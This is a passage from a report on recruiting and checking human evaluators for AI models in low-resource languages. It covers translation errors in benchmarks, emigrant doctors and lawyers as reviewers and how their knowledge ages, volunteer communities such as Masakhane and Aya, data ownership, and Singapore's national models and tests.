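| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Xitsonga | not reported | 8.2% |
| isiZulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |

Some of the errors changed the meaning. The Hausa version turned Planned Parenthood, an American health organisation, into "planned parents". The isiZulu version turned Whitehall, the London street, into a white wall. A Northern Sotho sentence about a Caesarean section implied that a girl called Nadia was both the baby and the patient.

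For the first version of FLORES, evaluators had already reviewed a fifth of the sentences in each language and required a score of at least 90 out of 100. The volunteers suspected that much of the Hausa was machine translation, because several of its wrong word choices matched those of Google Translate.

The large difference between the two Hausa parts may be due as much to the reviewers as to the translations. Corrected sentences in the test part needed about 40 edits per 100 words, compared with 19 in the development part. The volunteers may have corrected only serious errors in the test part, in which case 6.9% understates the errors there.

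The volunteers were students and researchers in computing and linguistics, so this was largely a check by bilingual generalists. They did well with names and grammar, but specialist vocabulary is harder. In Xitsonga, they replaced "Type 1" diabetes with a phrase meaning "the first type". That is better Xitsonga, but a nurse might prefer the English label if patients see it on their records. *AfriScience-MT* (2026), a project that translated scientific texts into six African languages, compiled glossaries of such terms as it went, with just over 100 to about 600 entries per language.

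Tests labelled as human-translated can still be poorly translated. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports ungrammatical Hindi in MMMLU, OpenAI's multilingual version of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Hindi speakers on the research team compared three versions of 50 questions without knowing where each came from. They gave 45% of their votes to a new translation by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 38% to Gemini's edit of the supposedly human translation, and about 17% to the unedited version.

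Software can't yet reliably check such labels. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tested whether GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 could tell machine translation from human work. Without examples, the models recognised between 14% and 46% of the machine-translated Swahili. Newer models may do better, but for now a developer would need a skilled speaker to examine a sample.

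AI checks of translation quality also miss many errors. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes an automated process that translated benchmarks into South Asian languages, then corrected and judged the translations. Native speakers reviewed some of the translations it had accepted and found only 73.1% of them valid. The share ranged from 95.9% in Nepali to 46.6% in Tamil. The most common faults were untranslated terms, mistranslations and missing text, all of which bilingual reviewers can find.

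Translation errors can affect the scores that developers report. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* found that models were less accurate on badly translated questions, even after accounting for faults in the original English and whether the model had answered the English version correctly. A developer could therefore mistake a bad translation for a model's poor knowledge of a language.

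Correcting a translation does not fix questions that make little sense abroad. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) recruited 200 professional and community annotators to examine 2,850 questions from the original English MMLU, and found that 28% required cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Model rankings changed more on the culturally sensitive questions than on the rest.

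The same annotators judged every sampled question in the Clinical Knowledge section to be free of cultural or regional content, but in the Japanese model-based estimate, most of HealthBench's grading criteria needed some adjustment. The two kinds of test aren't directly comparable, because an exam question about anatomy may have the same answer everywhere. But the annotators were looking for things like customs, landmarks and slang. Nobody asked them whether a national guideline would change the answer, and most people without medical training couldn't have judged that.

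### When bilingual reviewers disagree

Bilingual reviewers also make mistakes about language. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared two rounds of human scoring for English-to-Hindi and English-to-Thai translations. The two rounds agreed no better than chance, a problem that a single round would not have revealed. An AI model agreed much more with one round than the other, which suggests that one set of annotators had made systematic errors.

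Human editing can make a translation worse. *Evaluating Native-Speaker Preferences on Machine Translation and Post-Edits for Five African Languages* (El Oirghi, Gwadabe and Carpuat, 2026) found that native speakers of three of the five languages mostly preferred the raw machine translation to a version that a person had edited. The researchers attribute part of this preference to edits that made the text less fluent.

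For some languages, it is hard to find native speakers who read and write confidently. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) used three evaluators per language. The evaluators for Fongbe, which is spoken mainly in Benin, rated their own reading at 3 out of 5 and their writing at 2. They might be much better at judging spoken answers than written ones.

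Health workers who know the language well can check both the medical accuracy and the fluency of a translation. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) had two health professionals score medical translations into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, separately on each. They agreed closely on both scores for the human translations. Separate scores make it easier to spot a medical error in a fluent translation.

### Rohingya in Cox's Bazar

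A reviewer who speaks a closely related language can still misjudge what people will understand. Aid organisations have faced this problem in the camps for Rohingya refugees from Myanmar around Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh. Many local staff speak Chittagonian, which resembles Rohingya. CLEAR Global's *Learning review of language inclusion in the Rohingya response* (2023) cites a survey in which 74% of respondents said their organisation still used Chittagonian speakers for everyday communication with refugees.

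A former sexual and reproductive health worker told the reviewers that the two languages aren't similar enough to prevent misunderstandings. Many older people and children don't fully understand Chittagonian, which can be especially harmful when the subject is reproductive health or gender-based violence. A Chittagonian-speaking nurse might approve a chatbot's advice on contraception without realising that a grandmother in the camp would misunderstand it.

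Rohingya also has no widely used script. It is mainly spoken, although it has its own alphabet, created in the 1980s, and a more recent system based on Latin letters. Anyone writing a test has to choose one, and a high score would be little evidence that most refugees could use the answers. A linguist from the community would first ask who can read the chosen script and whether the chatbot should speak instead. Standard benchmarks don't address these questions because they use written prompts and written answers.

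### Dividing the work

Bilingual generalists can take over much of the work on wording and meaning if developers test their skills and have two people check a sample independently. They can compare translations with the originals, correct names and grammar, and find criteria that are unfinished, duplicated or contradictory. If they belong to the community that will use the model, they can also say which language variety and script its members understand.

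Translators and bilingual generalists can also correct some institutional details, such as emergency numbers and public services that they use themselves. Among the main changes each case needed, the Japanese specialists recorded guidelines in 19 cases, drugs and devices in 15, routes through the health system in 14, language in 11 and emergency contacts in 10. Most of the institutional work therefore needed somebody who knew Japanese medicine.

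Generalists can't reliably decide which answers are safe to skip. Before the specialists began, GPT-5.5 estimated how much work each rubric would need, and its estimate matched the specialist's in only 33 of 79 cases. Even two physicians agreed in only 43 of 80 cases. The project therefore had specialists review every case in full. A developer with fewer experts could have generalists reject answers with obvious faults, but should not treat the remaining answers as approved.

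The translated chest-pain rubric asked for Brazil's emergency numbers and deducted points from answers that didn't tell the user to take aspirin. A bilingual person living in Japan could correct the numbers, but a doctor would have to decide whether answers should recommend aspirin.

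## Professionals who have emigrated as reviewers

Emigrated doctors and lawyers usually know both languages and have the professional training that translators lack. A Japanese cardiologist who has moved to London, for example, could correct the emergency numbers in an AI's answer and judge its advice on aspirin. Emigrants can also be easier to hire. A developer in California can pay a Nigerian doctor in Houston under the same contract as its other reviewers in the US, without sending money abroad or learning Nigerian tax rules.

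Emigrants may also be freer to grade honestly. A lawyer who practises under an authoritarian government takes a risk if she confirms that an answer about the limits of police powers is correct. A lawyer abroad has less to fear, though the government may still be able to pressure her relatives.

Hiring emigrants also takes less care away from patients at home. When an obstetrician in Malawi spends an hour grading, the country may lose an hour of care, which does not happen when the grader is a Malawian obstetrician in Manchester.

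### The size of the pool

The best figures come from the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, working with WHO. Lauren, Ramalho and colleagues report that more than 606,000 doctors who trained abroad were working in OECD countries in 2023, 62% more than in 2010. About 830,000 doctors working there in 2020–21 were born abroad. Both totals exclude some OECD countries and the Gulf states, which also rely heavily on foreign health workers. Galvin (2025) reports that the number of foreign-trained doctors in WHO's European region, which extends into Central Asia, rose 58% in a decade.

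For some languages, emigrants could supply a lot of review time. About 17,000 doctors born in Nigeria work in OECD countries. If a fifth of them could write about medicine in Yoruba, and a tenth of those gave 100 hours a year, they would provide about 34,000 hours. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI's whole physician network provides roughly 25,000. For a few countries, emigrant doctors outnumber those who stayed. Lauren and colleagues estimate that 54% of Cameroonian-born doctors work in the OECD, though they warn that such rates are imprecise.

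The pool is smaller for most poor countries. WHO lists 55 countries with especially serious shortages of health workers. These countries have about a fifth of the world's people, but only 89,000 (11%) of the foreign-born doctors in the OECD were born there. More than half of those doctors were born in Pakistan or Nigeria, which leaves an average of about 800 for each of the other 53 countries. Fewer still would have the right language and specialty and be willing to review.

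Emigrant professionals may never have practised in the country where they were born. France has several thousand more doctors who were born in Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia than doctors who trained in those countries, because many came to France before or during their studies. A doctor who left Algiers at six may speak Arabic well but know nothing about Algerian hospitals.

A doctor's country of training can also be a misleading guide to their background. In Greece, about 80% of foreign-trained doctors are Greeks who studied abroad. Romania teaches around a third of its medical students in foreign languages, and the French are its largest group of international students. A doctor with a Romanian degree may therefore speak little Romanian. A developer should ask where candidates have practised and when they stopped.

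Canada is one of the few OECD countries whose census records both birthplace and place of training. In 2021, 36% of doctors who were born and trained abroad were working as doctors, compared with 90% of those born and trained in Canada. The OECD attributes the gap partly to long retraining programmes and complex licensing. About 20,000 foreign-born, foreign-trained doctors in Canada were not practising, and some would probably welcome paid review work, though they may not have treated a patient for years.

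These figures don't cover lawyers. A lawyer who emigrates usually has to requalify before practising, so many probably work in another country's law or leave the profession. Fewer of them are likely to have kept up with the law at home.

### Who leaves

Emigrants are an unrepresentative sample of their profession. Licensing exams, visas and flights cost money, so doctors from well-off urban families probably find it easier to leave. Those who went to school in English or French have a further advantage. Emigrant reviewers might therefore write the standard language fluently but not understand a farmer's dialect word for chest pain. The figure of nearly 99,000 doctors born in India also doesn't show how many could grade an answer in Telugu or Santali.

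Regional gaps matter in law too. In *Vietnamese Legal Ontology*, Bui and Tran Minh (2026) linked legal answers to the laws they cite and found that 72 local authorities in Vietnam had issued different decisions in 2024 under the same document number. A lawyer from Hanoi could easily check an answer against the wrong decision.

Politics may also affect who leaves. Russia, Iran, Syria and Cuba are among the 25 most common countries of birth for foreign-born doctors in the OECD. Many of these doctors moved for ordinary reasons, but some left because of their government. An exiled doctor might distrust an accurate description of a state clinic, while one still living in the country might be afraid to criticise a bad clinic. A panel that includes both is more likely to reveal such disagreements.

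### How local knowledge ages

In 2014 Thailand's Supreme Court ruled that a woman could not collect her dead sister's old-age benefit from the Social Security Fund, because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. An amendment the following year added siblings for cases with no closer heir. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark of Thai law, uses this case to show how a change in the law can make a correct answer wrong. A Thai lawyer who emigrated in 2014 and stopped keeping up with Thai law would mark today's correct answer wrong.

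She would still know how to read a statute and apply it to the facts. Some professional knowledge lasts for decades, while some can go out of date within a few years:

| Lasts | Can change quickly |
|---|---|
| Legal method | Statutes, deadlines and court fees |
| Anatomy and the basic action of drugs | Guidelines, drug lists and what clinics stock |
| Grammar | Slang, brand names and the names of public services |

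An Indian gynaecologist who left before public clinics offered Chhaya, for example, might be as puzzled by "the shadow pill" as a foreign doctor.

Even when a rule survives, its article number may change. Bui and Tran Minh compared Vietnam's labour codes of 2012 and 2019 and found 178 article numbers that appear in both, 155 of them with largely different wording. Annual leave, for example, moved from Article 111 to Article 113, and Article 111 now covers weekly rest. A lawyer who remembers the old code might reject a correct citation.

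A simple formula estimates how much of an emigrant's knowledge is still current:

share of rules unchanged = (1 − share that changes each year)^years

If 5% of the relevant rules change each year, about 66% are unchanged after eight years (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66). The 5% is only an illustration, but South Africa's list of recommended drugs for adult hospitals in its public health system lost entries at a similar rate. Between 1998 and 2006, it lost 123 of its 397 entries, so 69% remained (Perumal-Pillay and Suleman, 2016, *Quantitative evaluation of essential medicines lists*).

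Other rules change faster or slower. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* cites an older estimate that about half of a set of American clinical guidelines were outdated after 5.8 years. In the extreme case of COVID-19, *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* followed 1,182 recommendations from NICE, which writes England's clinical guidelines, and found a median life of 739 days. At the slow end, Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked their earlier benchmark, based on Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code, and found that only 2.3% of its citations were out of date after two years.

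The table converts these results into a constant yearly rate and applies it to eight years. Only the South African figure was measured over a period that long.

| Rules | Yearly rate of change | Unchanged after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 5% | 66% |
| Thai civil code citations (Akarajaradwong and colleagues) | 1.2% | 91% |
| South African hospital drugs (Perumal-Pillay and Suleman) | 4.5% | 69% |
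| American clinical guidelines | 11% | 38% |
| NICE COVID-19 recommendations | 29% | 6% |

The rows measure different things. The American figure counts whole guidelines, each with many recommendations. Some drugs left the South African list only because it began naming a class of equivalent drugs, so the count may overstate how much treatment changed.

The formula also ignores new rules and drugs. South Africa's hospital list gained 150 entries over the same eight years, so more than a third of the 2006 list was new. In 2008 the list for primary care gained 15 HIV drugs, probably because treatment was spreading to local clinics. A doctor who left in 2005 might approve an answer that sends a patient to a distant hospital for drugs the nearest clinic now has. WHO's list of essential medicines gained 2.6 drugs for each one it dropped between 1979 and 2017, according to *Essential medicines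 concept and health technology assessment approaches to prioritising medicines*.

An answer that depends on several rules goes out of date sooner than one that depends on a single rule. If an answer needs three rules and each has a 66% chance of being unchanged, the chance that all three are unchanged is about 29% (0.66³), assuming the rules change independently. In *NitiBench+*, 65% of individual citations are still current, but 71% of the questions depend on at least one section that has changed. The questions come from court decisions as far back as 1949.

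But not every amendment matters. Of the 759 *NitiBench+* questions affected by amendments but not by repeals, 331 involved only changes of wording. For example, one section used to divide marital property equally between "the man and the woman" and now refers to "each spouse". A lawyer who knew only the old text would still divide the property correctly.

Clinical guidelines also tend to change in steps. *Updated recommendations* examined nine NICE guidelines and found a median of 7.2 years between versions. A doctor's knowledge could therefore go out of date within months of leaving or stay current for years, depending on when the next edition appears. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) found at least one substantive change to a recommendation in 308 of 379 guideline revisions (81%).

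Knowledge of Vietnamese law also goes out of date unevenly. Bui and Tran Minh found that 57% of legal answers published online in 2023 cite at least one law that is no longer in force, nearly the same as for 2016 (59%) but far more than for 2025 (27%). Some of these answers were already outdated when they appeared, and the figures overstate how many are wrong because a new law may keep an old rule. Still, a Vietnamese lawyer who left three years ago may have nearly as much to relearn as one who left ten years ago.

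Emigrants and AI models can also make the same mistake, because both may have learned rules that have since changed. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on German statutes that were amended after the models' training ended. Without outside sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40% of the time, no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions, and its legal reasoning was never correct. The models rarely expressed uncertainty. A German lawyer who had emigrated before the amendments might recognise the old rule and approve the answer.

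A newer model with web search would often find the amendment. The emigrant might then reject the model's correct answer, and a developer who used that judgment in preference training would teach the model the repealed rule.

### Whether emigrants and residents judge differently

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether emigrants grade AI answers differently from colleagues at home. The nearest studies compare people from different countries. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), five people in each of five countries judged whether each English-language post was hateful. The country groups disagreed with one another more than randomly mixed groups of the same raters did, which suggests that culture affected the judgments. In *CultureBank* (2024), raters struggled to decide which of two answers was more culturally aware, partly because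 they did not belong to the culture in question. Neither study shows how years abroad affect the judgment of someone who does belong to the culture.

The effect may be small when reviewers check a drug dose and larger when they judge whether advice is practical. After ten years in a London hospital, a Nigerian obstetrician might see nothing wrong with the frequent ultrasound scans that HelpMum's physicians thought impractical for rural clinics.

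A developer could measure the difference with the kind of trial suggested earlier for nurses and doctors, using residents and emigrants from the same specialty. The trial should compare agreement between residents and emigrants with agreement among residents. If two residents agree with a kappa of 0.6, a kappa of 0.3 between a resident and an emigrant would suggest that emigration matters, but a kappa of 0.6 would not. The developer could also record when each emigrant last practised at home, to see whether disagreement grows with time away.

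### Dates, current sources and a resident colleague

Every question should include a date as well as a place. A reviewer can check an answer to "How much compensation can I get for being dismissed in Tanzania in March 2026?" but not to "How much compensation can I get?" *NitiBench+* gives the date of each case, and its graders apply the law in force on that day.

Reviewers also need the text that applied on that date, not just the right section number. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models the current text of the relevant sections instead of the text in force at the time of the case. Where the rule had changed, the models' average score fell by 0.45 points out of 10, but a measure that compared only section numbers did not detect the problem.

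Labeling legal sources with the dates they applied takes work. For *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), Chinese law students earned $15 an hour to label provisions with the dates each was in force, across 13 versions of China's criminal and procedural laws. Where a government publishes only amendments, somebody must also merge them into the original statute. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models merged only 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments exactly right, so a local lawyer should check the merged text. The paper also cites evidence that outdated documents can make models abandon correct answers, and that stating when the old evidence stopped applying helps larger models. Stating this would probably help emigrant reviewers too.

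Even with good sources, an emigrant needs a resident colleague. A resident should check any answer that depends on a guideline or statute that has changed since the emigrant last practised in the country. This is safer than asking emigrants to pass on only the answers they doubt, which would miss many errors because people don't know which rules have changed since they left. Software can do much of the date comparison where the law is online. Bui and Tran Minh listed 28,540 answers that cite laws no longer in force, with the replacement law and the date of the change, though they relied on a database's records rather than the official gazette.

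For tests without such records, people can label the questions. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three native speakers per question marked whether the answer depended on time or on regional knowledge. Professionals should label medical and legal questions. The resident should also check a random sample of the answers the emigrant is sure about, because guidelines don't cover recent local events, such as a clinic running out of a drug last week.

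## Volunteer research communities

Emigrant reviewers need colleagues who still live in their home countries, and volunteer research communities are one place to look for them. Thousands of people have written, translated or graded text through these groups, mostly without pay, because they want computers to work in their languages.

### Masakhane

Masakhane is a network of people who build language technology for Africa. It started in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school, as an open effort to develop machine translation, according to *Masakhane* (2020). Few African institutions took part in the field at the time. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) cites a count in which five of the 2,695 affiliations at the five main conferences in 2018 were African.

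The Masakhane network set no entry requirements, partly because relatively few people in sub-Saharan Africa go to university. Members talked on Slack, shared code on GitHub and met by video every week. They voted on the agenda and published notes for anyone who missed a meeting. Tutorials taught newcomers to train a translation model, so someone who joined because they wanted lessons translated into their language could end up building a system to do it. Within a year, Masakhane had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. Thirty-three of them had contributed 46 translation benchmarks, mostly from English into African languages.

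Most of the models in these benchmarks were trained on religious texts. To test them on other subjects, 11 members spent ten days correcting 707 translations of TED talks and a COVID-19 survey in nine languages, often with help from family or friends.

Their corrections revealed a problem that did not show in the automatic scores. The Igbo and Yoruba models had similar scores on religious text, but on the COVID-19 survey the Yoruba translations needed about 9 edits per 100 words and the Igbo ones about 85. Nekoto and colleagues attribute the difference to the many dialects of Igbo, which the model mixed together. A stricter Igbo evaluator could also explain some of it. Hausa was the only language in which two people independently corrected the same material, and their results had a correlation of just 0.56.

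Masakhane's later work includes datasets for identifying names and parts of speech in 20 African languages, according to SEWF's *AI*. Masakhane is also recruiting annotators to test its own annotation software, according to its *We're looking for testers*.

Masakhane, which began as a volunteer network, now also distributes grants. The Masakhane Research Foundation anchors the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which has grants and finance staff and a five-year plan covering more than 50 languages. The Hub chose four grantees from 93 shortlisted applicants in its 2025 call, according to The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap*.

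In 2026, the Hub launched a much larger programme, LINGUA Africa, with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org. It offered grants of $50,000 to $250,000 and computing credits (HapaKenya, *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI*, 2026). The programme drew more than 800 applications from 64 countries, and the Hub announced 26 winners at that year's Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos (Brittle Paper, *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa*, 2026).

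### How Aya gathered and checked its examples

Aya was a year-long project run by the research lab of Cohere, an AI company. It collected questions and model answers from fluent speakers, for use as the example answers that a model imitates early in training. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, describe three tasks:

1. Writing: a volunteer writes a question and an answer in a language they know well.
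2. Editing: a volunteer improves an existing pair, which might be another volunteer's work, a machine translation or an item from an older dataset.
3. Rating: volunteers judge the quality of the edited pairs.

Volunteers earned two points for a new pair and up to three for rating and editing an existing one, and a public leaderboard showed their totals. Halfway through, the organisers added a quality score based on other volunteers' ratings of each person's work. Answers then became noticeably longer, partly because the guidelines asked people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs.

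Volunteers also tended to approve longer examples, with a correlation of 0.27 between length and approval. This preference may help train a model to write fuller answers, but it is not a check on accuracy.

The organisers left out languages with fewer than 50 contributions and edits that changed fewer than five characters. The final dataset has 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, 31 of them low-resource. Volunteers wrote 138,844 pairs from scratch and edited the rest.

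### How unevenly Aya's volunteers shared the work

Aya had 2,997 registered users in 119 countries, but the median language had only 15 contributors. In 12 languages, five or fewer people produced everything. One person wrote and edited all the Zulu examples, although Zulu has about 28 million speakers. Sindhi had only one active volunteer, so the project's peer review could not work there.

The number of examples per language ranged from 14,597 in Malagasy to 79 in Kurdish. A high count didn't guarantee quality. One volunteer made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic but misunderstood the task, using one part of a passage as the "question" and the next part as the "answer". In a language with few contributors, one such misunderstanding could spoil much of the data.

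Volunteers contributed on five days on average, and only a small fraction took part for the whole year. The 35 motivated volunteers who started on Burmese withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar, and the Armenian coordinator dropped out because of a conflict in Armenia.

The project also built a test from machine-translated English questions, and hired professionals rather than volunteers to correct the translations in six languages. One question was which of "bleak" and "weary" is a species of fish. The Spanish translation turned "bleak" into a word meaning "discouraged", which made the question impossible to answer.

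Cohere's lab, now called Cohere Labs, has since moved on to building models and helping other people use them. Its Tiny Aya models work in more than 70 languages and can run on a phone. Cohere Labs (2026) describes a mentored programme in which researchers, students and others build projects with these finished models, which is different work from checking the models' answers. The lab says its wider research community has 4,500 members from 150 countries.

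### SEACrowd, AmericasNLP and Common Voice

Other communities ask their members for different kinds of work. SEACrowd gathers existing datasets for South-East Asian languages into a common format, so much of the work is finding and documenting material. AmericasNLP runs workshops and competitions on the indigenous languages of the Americas. Marivate cites a test published in 2022, covering about ten of these languages, in which models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. In most of the languages, models that had not been trained in the language did little better than guessing.

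Common Voice, a Mozilla Foundation project, asks volunteers to read sentences aloud. The recordings help software recognise speech, which matters for people who can't read or whose language is rarely written. But reading a sentence about malaria aloud doesn't require a volunteer to judge whether it is true.

### Language experts and licensed professionals

These communities mainly supply knowledge of language and culture. Aya accepted anyone proficient in a language and, at registration, collected details such as country, languages, dialects, age range and gender. Singh and colleagues do not mention asking for a profession, so a developer would struggle to identify the medical answers written by doctors. More than two-thirds of users were between 18 and 35, so few are likely to have had long careers in medicine or law.

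For many questions, volunteers are at least as qualified as a doctor or lawyer. Aya's Telugu volunteers added examples of Sathakam, a traditional form of poetry that chatbots handled very poorly. In Namibia, a Masakhane member held sessions with Damara speakers to collect and translate phrases about their clothing, songs and prayers.

Medical language was harder for Masakhane's evaluators, who had to discuss whether to borrow English terms in the COVID-19 survey. They found local news websites useful for settling such questions. A local nurse would know the word patients use for a symptom as well as the one journalists use on those sites.

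Volunteers may also live far from the people who will use the model. Marivate warns that global projects risk recruiting too many emigrants and people with good internet access. Aya, for example, had one registered user in Afghanistan, and much of its Pashto data may therefore have come from Pakistan or elsewhere.

The most promising exceptions are among the 26 new LINGUA Africa projects. Judging by the titles listed in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*, ten concern health and two concern law.

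| Organisation | Project | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Women Lawyers Association of Malawi | Access to justice for women and girls | Chichewa |
| SIMAD University, Somalia | SomaliLegalLM | Somali |
| World Health Organization, Kenya | Community-based language resources for health | Ten, including Swahili, Hausa and Chichewa |
| Africa Care Operating System, Ghana | Clinical language resources | Twi, Ga and Ewe |
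| TIP Global Health, United States | Clinical language resource for community health | Kirundi, Kinyarwanda and Somali |

The Malawian project stands out because the association's members are local experts who could grade a chatbot's answers about divorce or inheritance. But Microsoft does not say who will judge the answers in any of the projects, and the Hub only announced the awards in August 2026.

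Many of the health projects also focus on speech or vocabulary rather than medical advice. Makerere University in Uganda, for example, is recording speech about maternal and child health in five languages. The recordings should help a model understand a pregnant woman who describes her symptoms in Acholi, but someone else will have to check whether its advice to her is correct.

### A small group of experienced people

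The number of researchers working on African languages has grown quickly. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (Belay, Hussen and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,901 authors on 1,902 papers published since 2005. The yearly figures rose from 78 authors and 21 papers in 2006 to 1,103 authors and 287 papers in 2024.

Belay and colleagues report that only 52 authors, about 1% of the total, have written more than ten papers. That share is uncertain because their breakdown of authors by number of papers adds up to only 1,901 people. The small number of frequent authors is consistent with Marivate's observation that few computational linguists have deep expertise in any particular low-resource language.

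These counts are also a poor guide to how many people could review an AI answer. An author may be an engineer in Europe who speaks no African language, and most of the top contributing institutions are outside Africa. On the other hand, the survey doesn't count annotators who never became authors, and it leaves out papers without an English title and abstract. *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (2025), which reviewed five years of research, found that the work concentrated on a limited set of languages, tasks and countries.

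The same researchers appear on project after project. Vukosi Marivate co-authored Masakhane's 2020 paper, the survey by Belay and colleagues, and the correction of the FLORES test set. Julia Kreutzer worked on both Masakhane's paper and Aya. Authors don't necessarily label the data, but if each new project starts by contacting the same researchers, it will probably reach many of the same volunteers. Marivate also lists fatigue among the reasons coverage becomes uneven in long projects.

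Grants can pay for some of these people's time, but usually not for long. The leading funders of the papers in the survey are the US National Science Foundation, Google and South Africa's National Research Foundation. Marivate argues that funders tend to pay for new methods or computing power, although communities need lasting institutions. LINGUA Africa partly supports this argument, since its projects receive either cash with computing credits or credits alone, according to the Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement successful applicants*. Credits can't pay a Malawian lawyer to grade answers, or to update a test when the law changes after the grant ends.

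Well-meaning volunteers can do harm when nobody with enough knowledge checks their work. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes an *MIT Technology Review* investigation of websites in smaller languages that contain many machine-translation errors. Some of the people who added the machine-translated text wanted to help the language but couldn't tell whether the text was correct. AI developers then collect it as training data, so their models learn the mistakes.

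### Who gets paid and who owns the data

Critics call much of this work extractive, meaning that outsiders take a community's language and labour and keep most of the benefit. Marivate argues that communities often do demanding annotation work without fair recognition, money or a say over the resulting models. This can happen even in a project that treats its volunteers well. Aya's licence lets anyone use the dataset, including for commercial products, so a company could profit from the Zulu examples without paying the person who wrote them.

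Singh and colleagues report that Aya's contributors cared about community, identity and social justice, and wanted their languages to have a place in the digital economy, which suggests that they weren't looking for money. Some worked on examples with their grandparents. The project thanked committed volunteers with gifts but couldn't deliver any to Somalia, Yemen or Palestine (sending a T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294).

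Volunteers can gain skills and professional recognition. In a survey of some Masakhane members, 86.5% said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators, and more than ten went on to publish their own research at conference workshops. Masakhane's 2020 paper lists dozens of authors, starting with a symbol for the whole community. Open data can also benefit speakers directly. Aya's Malagasy coordinator planned events where people would use the dataset to build voice apps for those who can't read.

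These replies explain convincingly why people take part, but they don't settle who should control the results. Somebody may enjoy contributing and still object when a company sells the product back to their community. Relying on volunteers also excludes people who can't afford to work without pay. Doctors and lawyers with paying clients are less likely than students to need the experience or another publication.

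A large AI company could easily afford to pay contributors, even at professional rates. If each of Aya's 204,114 pairs took five minutes to write or edit, the work took about 17,000 hours. At $15 an hour, that would cost $255,000, slightly more than the largest LINGUA Africa grant. The real cost would be higher, because this estimate leaves out rating, discarded work and administration, and professionals would charge far more than $15.

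Several groups have tried to give communities more control through licences. Marivate points to the Esethu Framework and the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), both from Africa, and to Kaitiakitanga, an approach based on the Māori idea of guardianship. All three are based on the principle that communities should keep ownership of their language data and decide how others use it. Under such a licence, a community might let a local university use its recordings for free but require a foreign company to pay.

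Karya, an Indian organisation, pays people to produce language data. Marivate cites it when discussing how to fund this work after grants run out, along with ideas such as endowments and sharing revenue with commercial users.

Both approaches have drawbacks. Negotiating a licence and building trust slow data collection. A licence is also hard to enforce, because a community may never find out that a developer has trained a model on its data. Marivate also worries that researchers will find the ethics so daunting that they avoid smaller languages altogether. He would rather they built one carefully checked dataset that a community owns and needs than collected millions of unchecked examples.

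## National programmes for local-language evaluation

A government can keep paying reviewers after a volunteer project's grant runs out, and it can ask hospitals and universities to release staff. But building a model in a country's own language doesn't show whether ChatGPT gives its citizens good advice. A national programme is useful for oversight if it leaves behind people and tests that can be used to evaluate any developer's model.

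Advice to governments often puts other priorities ahead of evaluators. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, makes three main recommendations for languages with little data, covering investment in computing and data, research with language communities, and fair ownership of data. None is specifically about training or paying evaluators.

### Singapore's models and language tests

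Singapore publishes tests as well as models. In 2023 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched a two-year programme with S$70 million (about US$54 million) from the National Research Foundation. The programme supports two families of models, according to IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. MERaLiON specialises in speech, and SEA-LION, from the research programme AI Singapore, handles more than 13 South-East Asian languages.

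AI Singapore builds its SEA-LION models by training other developers' open models further on regional material. Earlier versions started from models by Google, Meta and Alibaba, and *SEA-LION v4* includes one built on Apertus, an open model from Swiss public research institutions. The newest version, described in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), starts from NVIDIA's Nemotron models. In its final training stage, it learned partly from example answers but mainly from a larger NVIDIA model that scored its responses piece by piece, which means that much of the judgment in Singapore's national model comes from an American company's model.

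Local people have more influence on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's test suite, which has a public leaderboard. The suite has five parts (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025): standard language tasks such as summarising; following instructions and holding a conversation; grammar; culture; and safety. Native speakers helped plan and build the datasets. Linguists worked with them to write the grammar questions by hand, then revised the questions until they sounded natural.

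Native speakers also localised an English test of whether models follow instructions. They removed instructions about capital letters, which Thai and Tamil don't have. The test multiplies a model's accuracy by the share of its answers in the right language, so a model that follows 80% of the instructions but uses the right language only 75% of the time scores 60%.

KALAHI, the cultural part of the original suite, has 150 prompts about situations Filipinos could face in daily life. AI Singapore wrote them with native speakers from the Philippines. Susanto and colleagues contrast this with tests based on opinion surveys, which can show what most people in a country believe but not how someone there would handle an awkward moment with a relative. Models originally chose from a list of responses. They now write their own, which is closer to real use, but an AI judge grades each one against criteria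 for that prompt, so no Filipino reads the answers.

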